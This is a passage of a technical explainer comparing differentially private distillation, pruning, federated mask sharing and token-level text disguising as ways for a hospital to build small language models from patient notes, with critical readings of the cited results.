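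Ngong and colleagues checked 50 outputs per dataset by hand and found 84% fewer language errors after DPRefine than after DP-SGD alone. Among the medical summaries, 96% had a grammar error after DP-SGD, 14% after DPRefine and 22% after training without privacy. The automatic scores were mixed. On news summaries, a measure of word overlap with the reference summary fell from 19.4 to 17.7, while a measure that compares meaning and penalises copying rose from 74.7 to 75.6.

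The medical results also leave it unclear whether the private data helped. On the measure of meaning, the model scored 74.97 after training on public synthetic text alone, 72.33 after DP-SGD on the private data and 72.93 after the final phase. If these scores are correct, the private data made the summaries worse by this measure. But the paper also reports 74.97 for GPT-4 on this task, so the model's 74.97 may be a copying error.

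### DP-OPD: noise only in the student

DistilDP's main drawback is that it runs DP-SGD on the larger model. Flemings and Annavaram acknowledge that only the student needs to be private and that a better method would add noise only when training the student, but they left this for future work. DP-OPD does this by using a teacher that was not trained on the notes.

Its name stands for differentially private on-policy distillation. A language model normally trains on text written by people, predicting each token from the real tokens before it, but in use it predicts each token from tokens it wrote itself. If it makes a small mistake, the text so far no longer resembles its training data, so the next prediction is likely to be worse, and the errors build up. This mismatch between training and use is called exposure bias. Khadem and colleagues argue that noisy training makes it worse, because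 a noisier student makes more small mistakes.

On-policy distillation trains the student on its own text, including its mistakes, while the teacher supplies soft labels at each position. In the experiments of *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026), on-policy and off-policy distillation differ only in whether the student or the teacher writes the training text.

Each step of DP-OPD works as follows:

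1. Draw a random batch of private records and take the opening of each, with its control code in front.
2. With probability $\lambda$, let the student continue all the openings itself. Otherwise, use the real continuations.
3. Run the teacher and the student on each text and compare their distributions at every position of the continuation.
4. Update the student with DP-SGD.

Here $\lambda$ is the share of steps in which the student generates the text, whereas in DistilDP it is the weight of the soft labels. A second setting, $\beta$, determines how the loss compares the two distributions. The loss is the forward KL divergence at $\beta=0$ and the reverse KL divergence at $\beta=1$. At $\beta=0.5$ it resembles the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two.

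The privacy argument is the same as for the student in DPKD. With the teacher fixed, Mrs A's note affects only her own gradient. This still holds when the student writes the text, because each continuation depends only on the opening of its own record, the student's current weights and fresh random numbers.

All this depends on the teacher being independent of the private data. Khadem and colleagues assume a teacher that is public or was trained on other data, but they also argue that the teacher uses no privacy budget because its calculations stay inside the training process. That argument is not enough, because the calculations of a teacher fine-tuned on the notes without noise would also stay inside the process, yet its soft labels would still leak information about the notes.

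Control codes are a smaller privacy problem here than in DistilDP. Khadem and colleagues list them as a possible leak, but each code affects training only through its own record's gradient, so the clipping and noise protect the code too.

### Perplexity at ε = 2

Both papers compress GPT-2 Large into DistilGPT-2, which has 82 million parameters, and measure the student's perplexity on real text. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token. A model with a perplexity of 44 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 44 equally likely tokens. The test data are Yelp reviews and patent abstracts from BigPatent, all cut to 128 tokens. The first and last rows of the table are for comparison.

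| Method | Where the noise goes | Yelp | BigPatent |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DistilGPT-2 before any training on these data* | | 65.46 | 57.42 |
| Synthetic text only | Teacher | 61.84 | 49.26 |
| DP-SGD alone | Student | 48.12 | 41.80 |
| DPKD | Teacher and student | 46.16 | 41.20 |
| DistilDP | Teacher | 44.15 | 32.43 |
| DP-OPD | Student | 41.68 | 30.63 |
| *GPT-2 Large trained with DP-SGD at ε = 1* | | 26.84 | 21.91 |

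DistilDP beat DP-SGD alone by 4 points on the reviews and 9 on the patents. On short encyclopaedia entries, it reached 49.11, compared with 60.81 for DP-SGD alone and 59.85 for DPKD. Flemings and Annavaram suggest that the gain was smaller on the Yelp reviews than on the patents because they had less synthetic text relative to the real text. They generated 400,000 synthetic reviews for 1.9 million real ones, but 200,000 synthetic patents for 150,000 real ones.

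The reported figures may slightly understate how well DPKD performs. Flemings and Annavaram split the privacy budget by simple addition, giving each of the two runs $\varepsilon=1$. Each run could have had an $\varepsilon$ of roughly 1.4 for the same total under the tighter composition formula for Gaussian noise.

Training on synthetic text alone did badly, far worse than the results of Yu and colleagues would suggest. Flemings and Annavaram report that the student easily overfitted the synthetic reviews, and they suspect that this method needs a much larger teacher. The way they generated the text probably contributed, because at each position the teacher could choose only among its 50 most likely tokens, and only among those that made up the top 90% of the probability. Rare words therefore almost never appeared, and a student trained on such text learns to give them almost no probability,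 which greatly raises its perplexity on real text. The soft labels don't have this problem because they contain the teacher's full distribution.

Classification depends less on rare words, which may be why synthetic reviews were good enough for predicting the star ratings. *How to DP-fy Your Data* reports that researchers disagree about whether to restrict the choice of tokens, and one of the studies it cites recommends no restriction.

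### What DistilDP's ablations show

Flemings and Annavaram varied several settings to see which parts of DistilDP mattered. All but the last of these tests used the Yelp reviews.

Training on the soft labels alone ($\lambda=1$) came close to the best result, while training only on the synthetic tokens as hard labels ($\lambda=0$) was much worse. The best value was $\lambda=0.4$, so the hard labels also helped.

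Increasing the number of synthetic reviews from 50,000 to 400,000 lowered the student's perplexity by 5 points, and perplexity was still falling at 400,000. Generating more text takes computing time but uses no privacy budget, so DistilDP might do better on Yelp than the table shows.

A temperature of 1 worked better than 2 or 5. Flemings and Annavaram suggest that higher temperatures make it harder for the student to learn how certain the teacher was, and that the factor $t^2$ lets the soft term dominate the loss.

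In the last test, on the patents, the student also learned to match the teacher's final hidden layer. This required a teacher with layers of the same width, so the teacher was the smallest GPT-2, which had a perplexity of 31.41. The student reached 37.17 with the extra term and 37.42 without it. It had reached 32.43 with GPT-2 Large as teacher, so the larger teacher improved the result by about 5 points, twenty times as much as matching the hidden layer did.

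### Is DP-OPD really better than DistilDP?

DP-OPD has the lowest perplexity in the table, but Khadem and colleagues ran only their own method and copied the figures for the other student models from the DistilDP paper. They trained on 200,000 patents, while Flemings and Annavaram used 150,000. With more records, each one appears in a smaller share of the batches, so the same $\varepsilon$ requires less noise.

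There is also a discrepancy in the settings. Khadem and colleagues say that their best configuration was $\lambda=0.5$ and $\beta=0.5$. Their only detailed ablation keeps $\lambda=1$, so the student writes all the text, and varies $\beta$ on the patents:

| $\beta$ | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on BigPatent | 30.63 | 32.63 | 32.76 | 33.58 | 34.31 |

The headline perplexity of 30.63 is the result for $\lambda=1$ and $\beta=0$. Either two settings gave the same perplexity to two decimal places, or the headline figure does not come from the configuration that the paper names. Only one of the five values of $\beta$ gave a lower perplexity than DistilDP's 32.43. These results are on the test set, so if Khadem and colleagues used them to choose the setting, the best figure slightly overstates the method's performance.

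Forward KL divergence gave the best result, whereas on-policy distillation normally uses reverse KL, according to *Trajectory Learnability for Offline On-Policy Distillation with Imperfect Teachers* (2026). This is unsurprising because the test measured perplexity, which, like forward KL, penalises a student for assigning almost no probability to plausible tokens. Reverse KL may produce better text but worse perplexity.

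Perplexity is also a poor test of whether on-policy training reduces exposure bias. It measures how well the student predicts the next token of real text given the real tokens before it, and exposure bias does not arise there. To show that on-policy training helped, Khadem and colleagues would need to evaluate the student's own text, or at least compare different values of $\lambda$. They give no figure for $\lambda=0$, which would combine the same public teacher with ordinary distillation. The comparison with DPKD does not replace that test, because DPKD's teacher was trained with noise and used half of the privacy budget. DP-OPD's advantage could come entirely from having a teacher that uses none of the budget.

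It is also unclear how much the student learned from the private records. At $\lambda=1$, training uses only the opening and code of each patent abstract, not its real continuation, and the target is the distribution of a public model. A student that matched its teacher perfectly would have the teacher's perplexity, but the results do not include that figure for the public GPT-2 Large. If it is already near 30 on patents, the student may mostly have learned what GPT-2 Large knew from public text. The hospital could then get much of the benefit by distilling on public openings from similar documents, with no noise and no privacy loss.

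DP-OPD beats DP-SGD alone by about 11 points on the patents, and the difference in the number of records is unlikely to explain this gap. Given these problems, its leads over DistilDP of 1.8 points on the patents and 2.5 on the reviews do not establish which method is better.

### Tests on newer models

GPT-2 and DistilGPT-2 date from 2019, and current small models start out much better. No one has yet repeated the perplexity comparison on newer models, but two studies test similar methods.

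In *How to Train Private Clinical Language Models*, the students were Llama 3.2 models, and they matched their teachers at assigning diagnosis codes. The study also tested simpler ways of training the same small model. In the distillation method, one teacher writes synthetic notes and another assigns codes to them. Each teacher trains with half of the privacy budget, and the student learns to match the second teacher's scores. The table shows micro-F1, where higher is better.

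| $\varepsilon$ | DP-SGD on the student | Synthetic notes only | Synthetic notes and soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.258 | 0.220 | 0.217 |
| 4 | 0.279 | 0.228 | 0.289 |
| 6 | 0.304 | 0.222 | 0.330 |
| *Training time on one GPU* | 5–10 hours | 14–15 hours | 38–49 hours |

Without privacy, the same model reached 0.521 after 3 hours of training. Distillation did better at the two larger budgets but worse at $\varepsilon=2$, where DistilDP had done so well on reviews and patents. It may have done worse there because its two teachers split the budget, which DistilDP avoids by using one teacher for both jobs. The lead at $\varepsilon=4$ is only 0.01, and the study used one random seed and little tuning, so that lead could be chance. Synthetic notes alone were no better at $\varepsilon=6$ than at $\varepsilon=2$, which suggests that the generator missed details that matter for diagnosis.

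The study generated 44,778 synthetic notes from control codes, one for each real note. If those codes contained the patients' own diagnoses, as in the method the study follows, the gap in the proof would be much larger than with Yelp reviews. The notes average 4.5 diagnoses each from a list of 50, so many patients would have a unique combination.

*Leaky Students* (Lu, Patterson and colleagues, 2026) studies on-policy distillation on current models. The public teacher sees each question together with a private reference answer, such as a doctor's annotation, while the student sees only the question. The teacher can therefore pass on private knowledge without having trained on it.

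Without noise, this leaked a great deal, even though the student never trained directly on the reference answers. The researchers attacked 15 Qwen and Gemma students trained on mathematics, medical questions or programming. They sampled new text from each student and compared its token probabilities with those of eight similar models that had not trained on the record being tested. The attacks had an average AUC of 0.875.

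They then used DP-SGD at $\varepsilon\approx 8$ to train a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 student with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 teacher. They trained only small added matrices (low-rank adaptation, or LoRA). The privacy argument for DP-OPD applies here too, because each reference answer affects only the soft labels for its own record. The attack's AUC fell to between 0.49 and 0.51, about chance level, but distillation also lost most of its benefit. The table shows the improvement over the untrained student in percentage points.

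| Training | Mathematics | Medical questions | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weights, no noise | +5.00 | +3.98 | +0.57 |
| LoRA, no noise | +2.50 | +2.46 | +0.14 |
| LoRA with DP-SGD | +1.67 | +0.04 | +0.07 |

Even the gain in mathematics is small. The test has 30 problems with eight attempts at each, so 1.67 points is four more correct answers out of 240. In the medical test, which is the most relevant to the hospital, the private records added almost nothing, even with a privacy budget four times as large as in the perplexity table. Lu and colleagues were not trying to find the best private method, so better tuning or more records might help. But their results suggest that DP-OPD's large gains with GPT-2 may not carry over to current models, which already have much of the knowledge a public teacher could provide.

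### When each method suits

The choice depends mainly on what knowledge the teacher needs. A public teacher may handle cardiology well, but it was not trained on the hospital's abbreviations, templates or mix of patients. It gives low probabilities to these local patterns, so its soft labels can steer the student away from them. The student can learn them only from the real continuations, through noisy gradients. The hospital could first fine-tune the teacher on public medical text without using any of the privacy budget. If it fine-tuned the teacher on its own notes with noise, it would have to split the budget between the two models, as in DPKD.

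DistilDP's teacher learns directly from the notes and can pass on what it learned without using more of the privacy budget. DistilDP suits a hospital that has many notes, wants several small models and can run DP-SGD on a large one. With DP-OPD, each additional student trained on the same notes uses more of the budget, so a hospital that wants one model for phones and another for laptops would have to divide its budget between them.

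DP-OPD needs less hardware. Khadem and colleagues trained on a single graphics card, which took a little over two days for the patents and nearly four for the reviews. The teacher has to process text at every step, but it needs no training. If the hospital has only one modest machine, this may be reason enough to choose DP-OPD.

DP-OPD sends the openings of real notes to the teacher throughout training, and DistilDP trains its teacher on the raw notes, so either method protects patients from the company only if the hospital runs the teacher itself. A hospital that can't do that needs a method that disguises the notes or replaces them with synthetic text before sending any text out.

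## Pruning a model while it trains with noise

Distillation trains a second, smaller model, which scored about five points below the large one in the 2022 tests, even when it started from layers of the public BERT. Mireshghallah and colleagues therefore also tried pruning the large model during its noisy training. With this method, the hospital trains one model instead of two and doesn't need a public model of the right size to start from.

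Because a pruning mask can reveal a patient's note, the choice of what to remove needs the same protection as the weights that remain.

### Choices that use the privacy budget

Choosing at random which weights to remove uses no privacy budget because the choice doesn't depend on the notes. Removing the smallest weights of a model already trained with DP-SGD uses no additional budget because it is post-processing. But this pruning lowers accuracy, and retraining on the notes to recover it uses more of the budget. Retraining on synthetic text that the privately trained model generated before pruning would not use any more.

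Most methods for pruning current language models read data. According to *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026), structured methods typically run a calibration set, a small sample of texts, through the model to estimate how much each layer matters. A common score compares the model's internal representation of the text before and after a layer, and engineers remove the layers that change it least. *StructLens* (2026) tested such scores using ten Wikipedia passages for calibration. If the hospital used ten of its notes instead, Mrs A's note could contribute a tenth of every layer's score, with no noise to hide it. The choice of layers would then have no finite $\varepsilon$, and using DP-SGD afterwards could not fix that.

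Using public calibration text avoids the problem but may lead to choosing the wrong layers. In *Rethinking Layer Relevance*, scores from one dataset worked well on most tasks, while scores from another severely hurt performance on other tasks. The hospital could instead add noise to the scores, which uses some of its privacy budget, or compute them on synthetic text that already has a privacy guarantee.

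### Removing whole layers

DPIMP (differentially private iterative magnitude pruning) avoids calibration data by looking only at the size of the weights. Ordinary iterative magnitude pruning trains a model for a while, removes a small share of the weights closest to zero, and repeats this until the model is small enough. The structured version of DPIMP removes a whole layer each time:

1. Fine-tune the public BERT on the private data for $N$ steps of DP-SGD.
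2. Mark the smallest $\alpha\%$ of all remaining weights.
3. Count the marked weights in each layer and remove the layer that has the most.
4. Repeat until six of the 12 layers are gone.
5. Fine-tune what is left for $M$ more steps of DP-SGD.

Suppose a model has four layers of 1,000 weights each, and $\alpha=10$. The 400 smallest weights might be spread over the layers as 90, 60, 170 and 80. The method removes the third layer, although 830 of its weights are not among the 400 smallest.

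Steps 2 and 3 use no privacy budget because they read only weights that DP-SGD produced. Every DP-SGD step uses some, including those that train layers the algorithm later removes. Mireshghallah and colleagues divided the budget equally among the iterations. The hospital would also have to fix $\alpha$, $N$ and $M$ in advance, or set aside some of the budget to tune them on its notes.

The table gives accuracy in per cent at $\varepsilon<4.25$ on the same four language tasks as before.

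| Model | MNLI | QQP | QNLI | SST-2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full BERT, 12 layers | 77.8 | 84.7 | 87.8 | 90.5 | 85.2 |
| DistilBERT, six layers | 73.0 | 84.3 | 82.8 | 87.7 | 81.9 |
| Public BERT cut to six layers before training | 71.7 | 82.4 | 83.2 | 82.7 | 80.0 |
| Structured DPIMP, six layers | 72.9 | 83.1 | 82.5 | 85.7 | 81.0 |
| Unstructured DPIMP, half the weights | 76.8 | 84.0 | 85.7 | 87.6 | 83.5 |

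Choosing the layers during private training gained one point over cutting the public BERT beforehand. Most of that gain came from SST-2, and the method did slightly worse on QNLI. DistilBERT still scored 0.9 points higher on average, so structured DPIMP is mainly useful when no one has published a small model of the required shape.

### Removing single weights

The unstructured version can remove weights from anywhere in the model. To remove half of them in steps of 10%, it works as follows:

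1. Fine-tune the public BERT on the private data for $N$ steps of DP-SGD.
2. Set the smallest 10% of the weights to zero.
3. Reset all the other weights to their original public values.
4. Repeat, with 20% of the weights at zero after the second round, 30% after the third, and so on up to 50%.
5. Fine-tune the surviving weights for $M$ more steps of DP-SGD.

The reset tests a version of the lottery ticket hypothesis, the conjecture that a large network contains a much smaller one that can learn the task nearly as well from the same starting weights. The result partly supports the hypothesis. The half-pruned BERT scored 83.5, 1.7 points below the full model and 1.6 above DistilBERT. It beat DistilBERT only on MNLI and QNLI, and was level or slightly behind on the other two tasks.

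The reset also discards everything the model learned in five rounds of noisy training except the list of removed weights, so the model has to relearn the task with the remaining privacy budget. Removing the smallest weights of the public BERT before any private training would leave the whole budget for fine-tuning. The main results don't include this comparison, so it is unclear whether the private search justified the budget it used.

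### Why the reset weights are not public

After the last reset, every surviving weight has the value that anyone can download with BERT. The hospital also discards the weights it trained during the search, but the search still needs noise because the private data influence which weights survive. Using DP-SGD only for the final fine-tuning would leave that choice unprotected.

The list of removed weights would still be computed from the notes without added noise, and such a list can reveal whether Mrs A's note was in the data. Anyone can recover the list by comparing the reset model with the public BERT. Final fine-tuning with DP-SGD doesn't hide it, because removed weights stay at zero.

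Mireshghallah and colleagues therefore use DP-SGD in every round. The weights at the end of each round are then differentially private, and so is any list of the smallest ones. The hospital has to count every round toward its privacy budget, including those whose trained weights it discards.

### What a half-empty model saves

Mireshghallah and colleagues measured compression by the number of zeros, not by speed. A graphics processor multiplies weights in regular blocks, and scattered zeros make the blocks irregular without emptying them. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) concludes that models with scattered zeros cannot match the efficiency of dense ones on this hardware. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026) notes that the official routines for skipping zeros often run slower than ordinary multiplication, and offers faster routines.

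Removing weights in blocks makes a model faster than removing scattered weights. *Learning Structured Sparsity for Large Models* (2026) tested layers in which only 5% of the entries in the sparse part were nonzero. With purpose-built software, these layers ran 1.49 times as fast as dense layers when the nonzero entries lay in 16-by-16 blocks, and 2.33 times as fast with 64-by-64 blocks. Layers with scattered nonzero entries were far slower. A model that keeps half its weights gains much less speed.

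Ordinary processors may suit the hospital better. In *Leave it to the Specialist* (2025), a specialised program for them ran LLaMA-2 7B 1.8 times as fast with half the weights removed and 3.3 times as fast with 80% removed. Removing weights also shrinks the file. If each weight is stored in 16 bits, removing half of them reduces the average from 16 bits per weight to 9, including one bit to record whether the weight is there.

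The choice between the two forms of DPIMP depends on the hospital's machine. If the machine lacks such software, the six-layer model runs faster but is 2.5 points less accurate.

### Pruning to make noisy training easier

Researchers also use pruning to improve DP-SGD rather than to shrink the model. DP-SGD adds noise to every weight it trains, so the total length of the noise grows with the square root of the number of weights. With the clipping threshold fixed at $C$, it is about $1{,}000\,\sigma C$ for a million trained weights and about $316\,\sigma C$ for 100,000. Leaving some weights untrained also shortens each gradient, so clipping removes less of it.

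The price is that the frozen weights learn nothing. Sha, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DP-SelFT*, put both effects into a bound on the expected loss after one noisy step:

$$\mathbb E\big[F(\theta^+)\big]\le F(\theta)-\eta\,\langle\nabla F_\Lambda,\,g_\Lambda\rangle+\frac{\beta\eta^2}{2}\Big(\lVert g_\Lambda\rVert^2+d_\Lambda\,\sigma^2C^2\Big)$$

Here $F$ is the loss on the private data, $\Lambda$ is the set of trained weights and $d_\Lambda$ is their number. The clipped gradient is $g_\Lambda$, the step size is $\eta$, and $\beta$ limits how quickly the gradient of the loss can change. Training fewer weights reduces the damage from the noise (the last term), but it also reduces the progress made (the second term).

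In *Differential Privacy Meets Neural Network Pruning*, Adamczewski and Park (2023) tested two ways of training fewer weights. Parameter freezing picks a fixed set of weights before private training begins, while parameter selection picks a new set at every step. Neither method removes weights, so the model stays the same size. They trained a small image network first on CIFAR-100, which they treated as public, and then on CIFAR-10 as the private data. The table shows accuracy in per cent when they picked the weights at random.

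| $\varepsilon$ | DP-SGD on all weights | Freezing | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 68.5 | 72.1 | 70.1 |
| 5 | 79.8 | 81.1 | 80.0 |
| 8 | 81.3 | 81.8 | 81.9 |

Freezing helped most when the noise was strongest, as the bound would suggest. On MNIST, which needs only a tiny network, it was slightly worse than plain DP-SGD at $\varepsilon=2$ (97.0% against 97.5%). Picking weights by size was no better than picking them at random. Like random picking, it uses no privacy budget, because the weights are public at the start and differentially private after each noisy step. The figures appear to come from the best of several pruning rates, which favours the new methods. The choice of public data mattered far more than the rule for picking weights. After pre-training on photographs of house numbers instead of CIFAR-100, the network scored 11.9% at $\varepsilon=2$, close to the 10% expected from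 guessing among ten classes.

Later gains were smaller. *Pre-Pruning and Gradient-Dropping Improve Differentially Private Image Classification* (Adamczewski, He and Park, 2023) compared three ways of pruning a network before DP-SGD: random pruning, Synflow and DP-SNIP. Synflow scores each connection from the weights alone, by how much it contributes to the flow from input to output. DP-SNIP uses clipped and noisy gradients to estimate how much the loss depends on each connection, so it uses some of the privacy budget. Synflow did best with heavy pruning, and the other two did better with light pruning. On CIFAR-10 at $\varepsilon=1$, pre-pruning raised accuracy from 56.8% to 57.4%. On CIFAR-100, the main table shows a gain of 1.2 points, but a more detailed table lists the same result one point lower, which would leave a gain of only 0.2 points.

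### Using private data to pick the weights

Private gradients could show which weights most need training, but the noise can hide that information. *SPARTA* (Makni, Xu and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned a fifth of an image network's weights at $\varepsilon=1$. Choosing those weights using ordinary DP-SGD gradients gave 77.9% accuracy, and choosing them at random gave 77.8%.

Their own method scores whole rows of weights. It takes the absolute value of each example's clipped gradient, adds noise and then sums over the row. If a row has 400 weights of similar importance, the sum is 400 times as large as for one weight, while the independent noise is only 20 times as large. Taking absolute values after adding the noise would make all the noise positive and stop it cancelling. The method uses one pass over the data for scoring instead of training, so the total $\varepsilon$ is the same as for ordinary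 DP-SGD with the same number of passes.

This raised accuracy to 78.8%, compared with 79.3% for a mask computed without noise, which is not private. In larger tests at $\varepsilon=2$, SPARTA beat training all the weights by 0.5 to 8.4 points. But it beat a mask based on the size of the public weights, which uses no private data, by only 0.1 to 0.6 points.

Sha and colleagues applied the idea to language models and picked whole layers. Their method has three stages:

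1. A commercial language model writes candidate texts from a generic prompt such as "write a movie review". Each private record then votes for the candidate most like it, and noisy vote counts decide which candidates to keep and how to label them. This uses $\varepsilon=0.3$.
2. The method trains temporary copies of the model on these texts, each with a different set of layers unfrozen, and keeps the set that performs best. During these trials it adds the most damaging disturbance of the same size as the later noise.
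3. DP-SGD, in a variant with an adaptive step size, trains the chosen layers on the private data with the rest of the budget.

Compared with training all the layers, the method raised average accuracy on four tasks at $\varepsilon=5$ from 65.0% to 67.3% for OPT-350M and from 74.8% to 76.1% for RoBERTa-Large. When the layers were chosen after trials without the added disturbance, accuracy on MNLI at $\varepsilon=1$ was 67.0%, compared with 77.0% for the full method and 76.3% for training all the layers. The settings include 300 steps of "non-DP pre-fine-tuning", which the privacy analysis doesn't count, so the stated $\varepsilon$ holds only if those steps use no private records, and this needs checking before anyone relies on the guarantee.

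The word "pruning" in a title can therefore mislead a hospital that wants a smaller model. *Dual-Priv Pruning* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2025) discards some image tokens and skips weak updates after DP-SGD has added its noise. This is valid post-processing and saves memory during training, but the finished model has as many weights as before.

### Several hospitals pruning one model

A group of hospitals might want to prune a shared model using all their notes without pooling them. Bai, Li and colleagues (2024), in *FedSpaLLM*, had each client prune its own copy of a language model on private data and send the result to a server, which averaged the copies. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Federated Pruning for Large Language Models*, proposed FedPrLLM, in which clients send only masks:

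1. Each client runs its private texts through the public model and scores every weight. The score is $|W_{ij}|\cdot\lVert X_j\rVert_2$, the size of the weight times the strength of the input it receives on those texts.
2. The client marks the lowest-scoring weights for removal and sends the server this list of zeros and ones.
3. The server counts how many clients marked each weight and removes those with the most votes.

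In the tests, each of 64 clients had two texts of 2,048 tokens. The unpruned LLaMA-2 7B had a perplexity of 5.11 on encyclopaedia text. With half the weights removed, its perplexity was 6.48, compared with 6.46 when the server had all the texts and 6.63 when a client pruned alone. One round of communication worked as well as pruning layer by layer.

FedPrLLM has no formal privacy guarantee, although Guo and colleagues describe it as preserving privacy because neither texts nor trained weights leave the client. The clients add no noise, and the server has the public weights, so it can infer something about a client's texts from its mask. Suppose two weights in the same row are 0.2 and 0.1, and the client removes only the larger one. The server can then infer that the second input was at least twice as strong as the first on that client's texts. A layer has thousands of rows, and each row allows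 more comparisons of the same inputs. No one has shown how much text the server could recover from these strengths, but nothing in the design limits it.

Adding enough noise to make the votes differentially private looks impractical. In the worst case, one note could change a client's vote on every weight. For a layer of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, this would change the vote counts by 4,096 in Euclidean norm. Even $\varepsilon=4$ for this layer alone would then need noise with a standard deviation above 4,000 on each count, while the counts range only from 0 to 64.

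Random masks avoid the leak but don't use the information in the notes. In *Reconciling Security and Communication Efficiency in Federated Learning* (2022), all clients shorten their messages with the same random mask, which reveals nothing about the notes. In *Towards Privacy-Preserving and Heterogeneity-aware Split Federated Learning via Probabilistic Masking* (2025), each client instead learns a probability for each mask entry and sends a mask drawn from those probabilities. This makes the client's data harder to reconstruct but doesn't by itself give a finite $\varepsilon$. For example, if an entry could be 1 only when Mrs A's note is in the data, a 1 there would prove that the note was present.

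### Pruning current language models privately

No published work appears to test DPIMP, or any other method that prunes during noisy training, on a current language model. DPIMP's rule of pruning by weight size may not carry over to one. Guo and colleagues also pruned LLaMA-3 8B by weight size alone, within each column of a layer's weights, and perplexity rose from 7.46 to 83.67. It rose only to 11.00 with the score that takes the inputs into account. DPIMP's further training might repair some of the larger loss, but every step of that training would add noise.

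The calibration texts in that test came from C4, a public collection of web pages. A hospital could also calibrate on public text, which would use none of its privacy budget, and then use the whole budget to fine-tune the pruned model with DP-SGD. The closest evidence is from image classification. Adamczewski, He and Park pre-pruned 80% of a public network with Synflow, and after private training at $\varepsilon=1$ it lost only 0.3 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.9 on CIFAR-100. However, they describe pre-pruning both as removing weights and as leaving them untrained, and the result is evidence about compression only if they removed the weights.

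Public web text may be a poor guide to which layers matter for clinical notes. Fan and colleagues have the server score layers on synthetic text derived from the client's disguised notes, so the choice of layers is covered by that text's privacy guarantee.

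## Clients that send disguised text to a server's large model

When the hospital keeps its notes and the company keeps its large model, the hospital can send the company disguised text. It can replace words in its notes at random before sending them, or it can send artificial text from a generator that it trained with noise. PPC-GPT, by Fan and colleagues, also starts from disguised text, but its server sends back a compressed model.

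### Replacing one token at a time

The usual way to disguise text is the exponential mechanism, which the hospital applies to each token on its own machine. For a token $x$, it needs a set $Y$ of possible replacements, including $x$ itself, and a score $u(x,y)$ for how well each candidate $y$ can stand in for $x$. The score is often the cosine similarity of the two tokens' embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent their meanings), which equals 1 when the tokens are identical. The mechanism then picks $y$ with probability

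$$\Pr[y\mid x]=\frac{\exp\big(\varepsilon\,u(x,y)/(2\Delta u)\big)}{\sum_{y'\in Y}\exp\big(\varepsilon\,u(x,y')/(2\Delta u)\big)}$$

The sensitivity $\Delta u$ is the largest amount by which changing the original token can change any candidate's score. Changing the original token from $x$ to $x'$ therefore moves each exponent by at most $\varepsilon/2$. The numerator and denominator each change by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon/2}$, so the probability of any replacement changes by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. This is $\varepsilon$-differential privacy for one token, with $\delta=0$.

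Suppose the token is "bronchitis" and there are 20 candidates. The original scores 1, the other 19 score 0.5 each, and the sensitivity is 1. At $\varepsilon=3$ the original has a weight of $e^{1.5}=4.48$ and each of the others has a weight of $e^{0.75}=2.12$, so "bronchitis" stays unchanged with probability $4.48/(4.48+19\times2.12)$, or 10%. At $\varepsilon=10$ the probability is 39%.

### From one token to a whole prompt

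A prompt has many tokens, and their privacy losses add up. If the hospital disguises a 30-token prompt at $\varepsilon=3$ per token, simple composition gives $\varepsilon=90$ for the whole prompt. The table extends the example to this prompt.

| $\varepsilon$ per token | Chance that a token survives | Average number of survivors out of 30 | Composed $\varepsilon$ for the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
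| 0.1 | 5.1% | 1.5 | 3 |
| 1 | 6.3% | 1.9 | 30 |
| 3 | 10.0% | 3.0 | 90 |
| 10 | 39.1% | 11.7 | 300 |

To protect the whole prompt at $\varepsilon=3$, the hospital would have to choose replacements almost uniformly at random, which would keep the original about 5% of the time. At $\varepsilon=90$, the bound guarantees almost no privacy, since it allows the server to consider one prompt $10^{39}$ times as likely as another.

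The bound is loose in this example. Each unchanged token makes the original only 2.1 times as likely as another candidate, and most tokens are changed. A typical disguised prompt would make the true prompt about 3 times as likely as one particular alternative. But the scores in the example are artificial, and a real server could also use information about which words tend to occur together.

Real texts are often longer than 30 tokens. In *The Double-edged Sword of LLM-based Data Reconstruction*, Meisenbacher, Bodea and colleagues (2025) multiplied a per-word $\varepsilon$ of 3 by the average length of the texts they studied and got a total of 231 for an email, 625 for a restaurant or shop review and 914 for a post on a mental-health forum.

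The per-token guarantee can also be weaker than it looks. Nearly all work on disguising single words uses metric differential privacy, which replaces $e^{\varepsilon}$ with $e^{\varepsilon d(x,x')}$, where $d(x,x')$ is the distance between words $x$ and $x'$. Similar words are then hard to tell apart, but distant words such as "asthma" and "HIV" get less protection, even though a patient would most want to hide that kind of difference. Some methods also choose each word's replacement from a short list of similar words. If the list for "HIV" contains "AIDS" and the list for "asthma" doesn't, a server that receives "AIDS" can rule out "asthma", so the guarantee doesn't hold for that pair at any finite $\varepsilon$.

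### FedCoT: explanations of a disguised question

*FedCoT* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses the exponential mechanism to obtain rationales from a semi-honest server. It builds on an earlier version posted as *PDSS* (Fan, Kang and colleagues, 2024). A separate paper, *FedCoT: Communication-Efficient Federated Reasoning Enhancement for Large Language Models* (2025), concerns joint training by many clients and does not distill from a central model.

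An example from the 2024 version shows the four steps:

1. The client disguises a multiple-choice question. "A person broke up with me, what do I have now?" becomes "A Students unhappy up offers me, Whit do I find now?", and the answer "broken heart" becomes "disappointed craft".
2. The server's large model explains its answer to the disguised question. It reasons that the student is unhappy, so "disappointed craft" fits best.
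3. A small model at the client reads the true question, the disguised question and the server's rationale, and rewrites the rationale to fit the true question. It now argues for "broken heart".
4. The client trains a second small model on its own questions.

This last training has two tasks. For each question $x$, the model learns to give the correct answer $y$ and to write the decoded rationale $r$, with the loss

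$$\mathcal L=\mathrm{CE}\big(y,f(x)\big)+\mathrm{CE}\big(r,f(x)\big)$$

where $f$ is the small model. A rationale contains facts and reasoning that a bare answer omits, so the model can learn more from each labelled question.

In this example, one of the five answers, "schizophrenia", reached the server unchanged. The mechanism replaces only tokens in a chosen set of inputs, and even those can stay unchanged by chance. The disguised text also keeps the question's length, its grammatical form and the number of answers.

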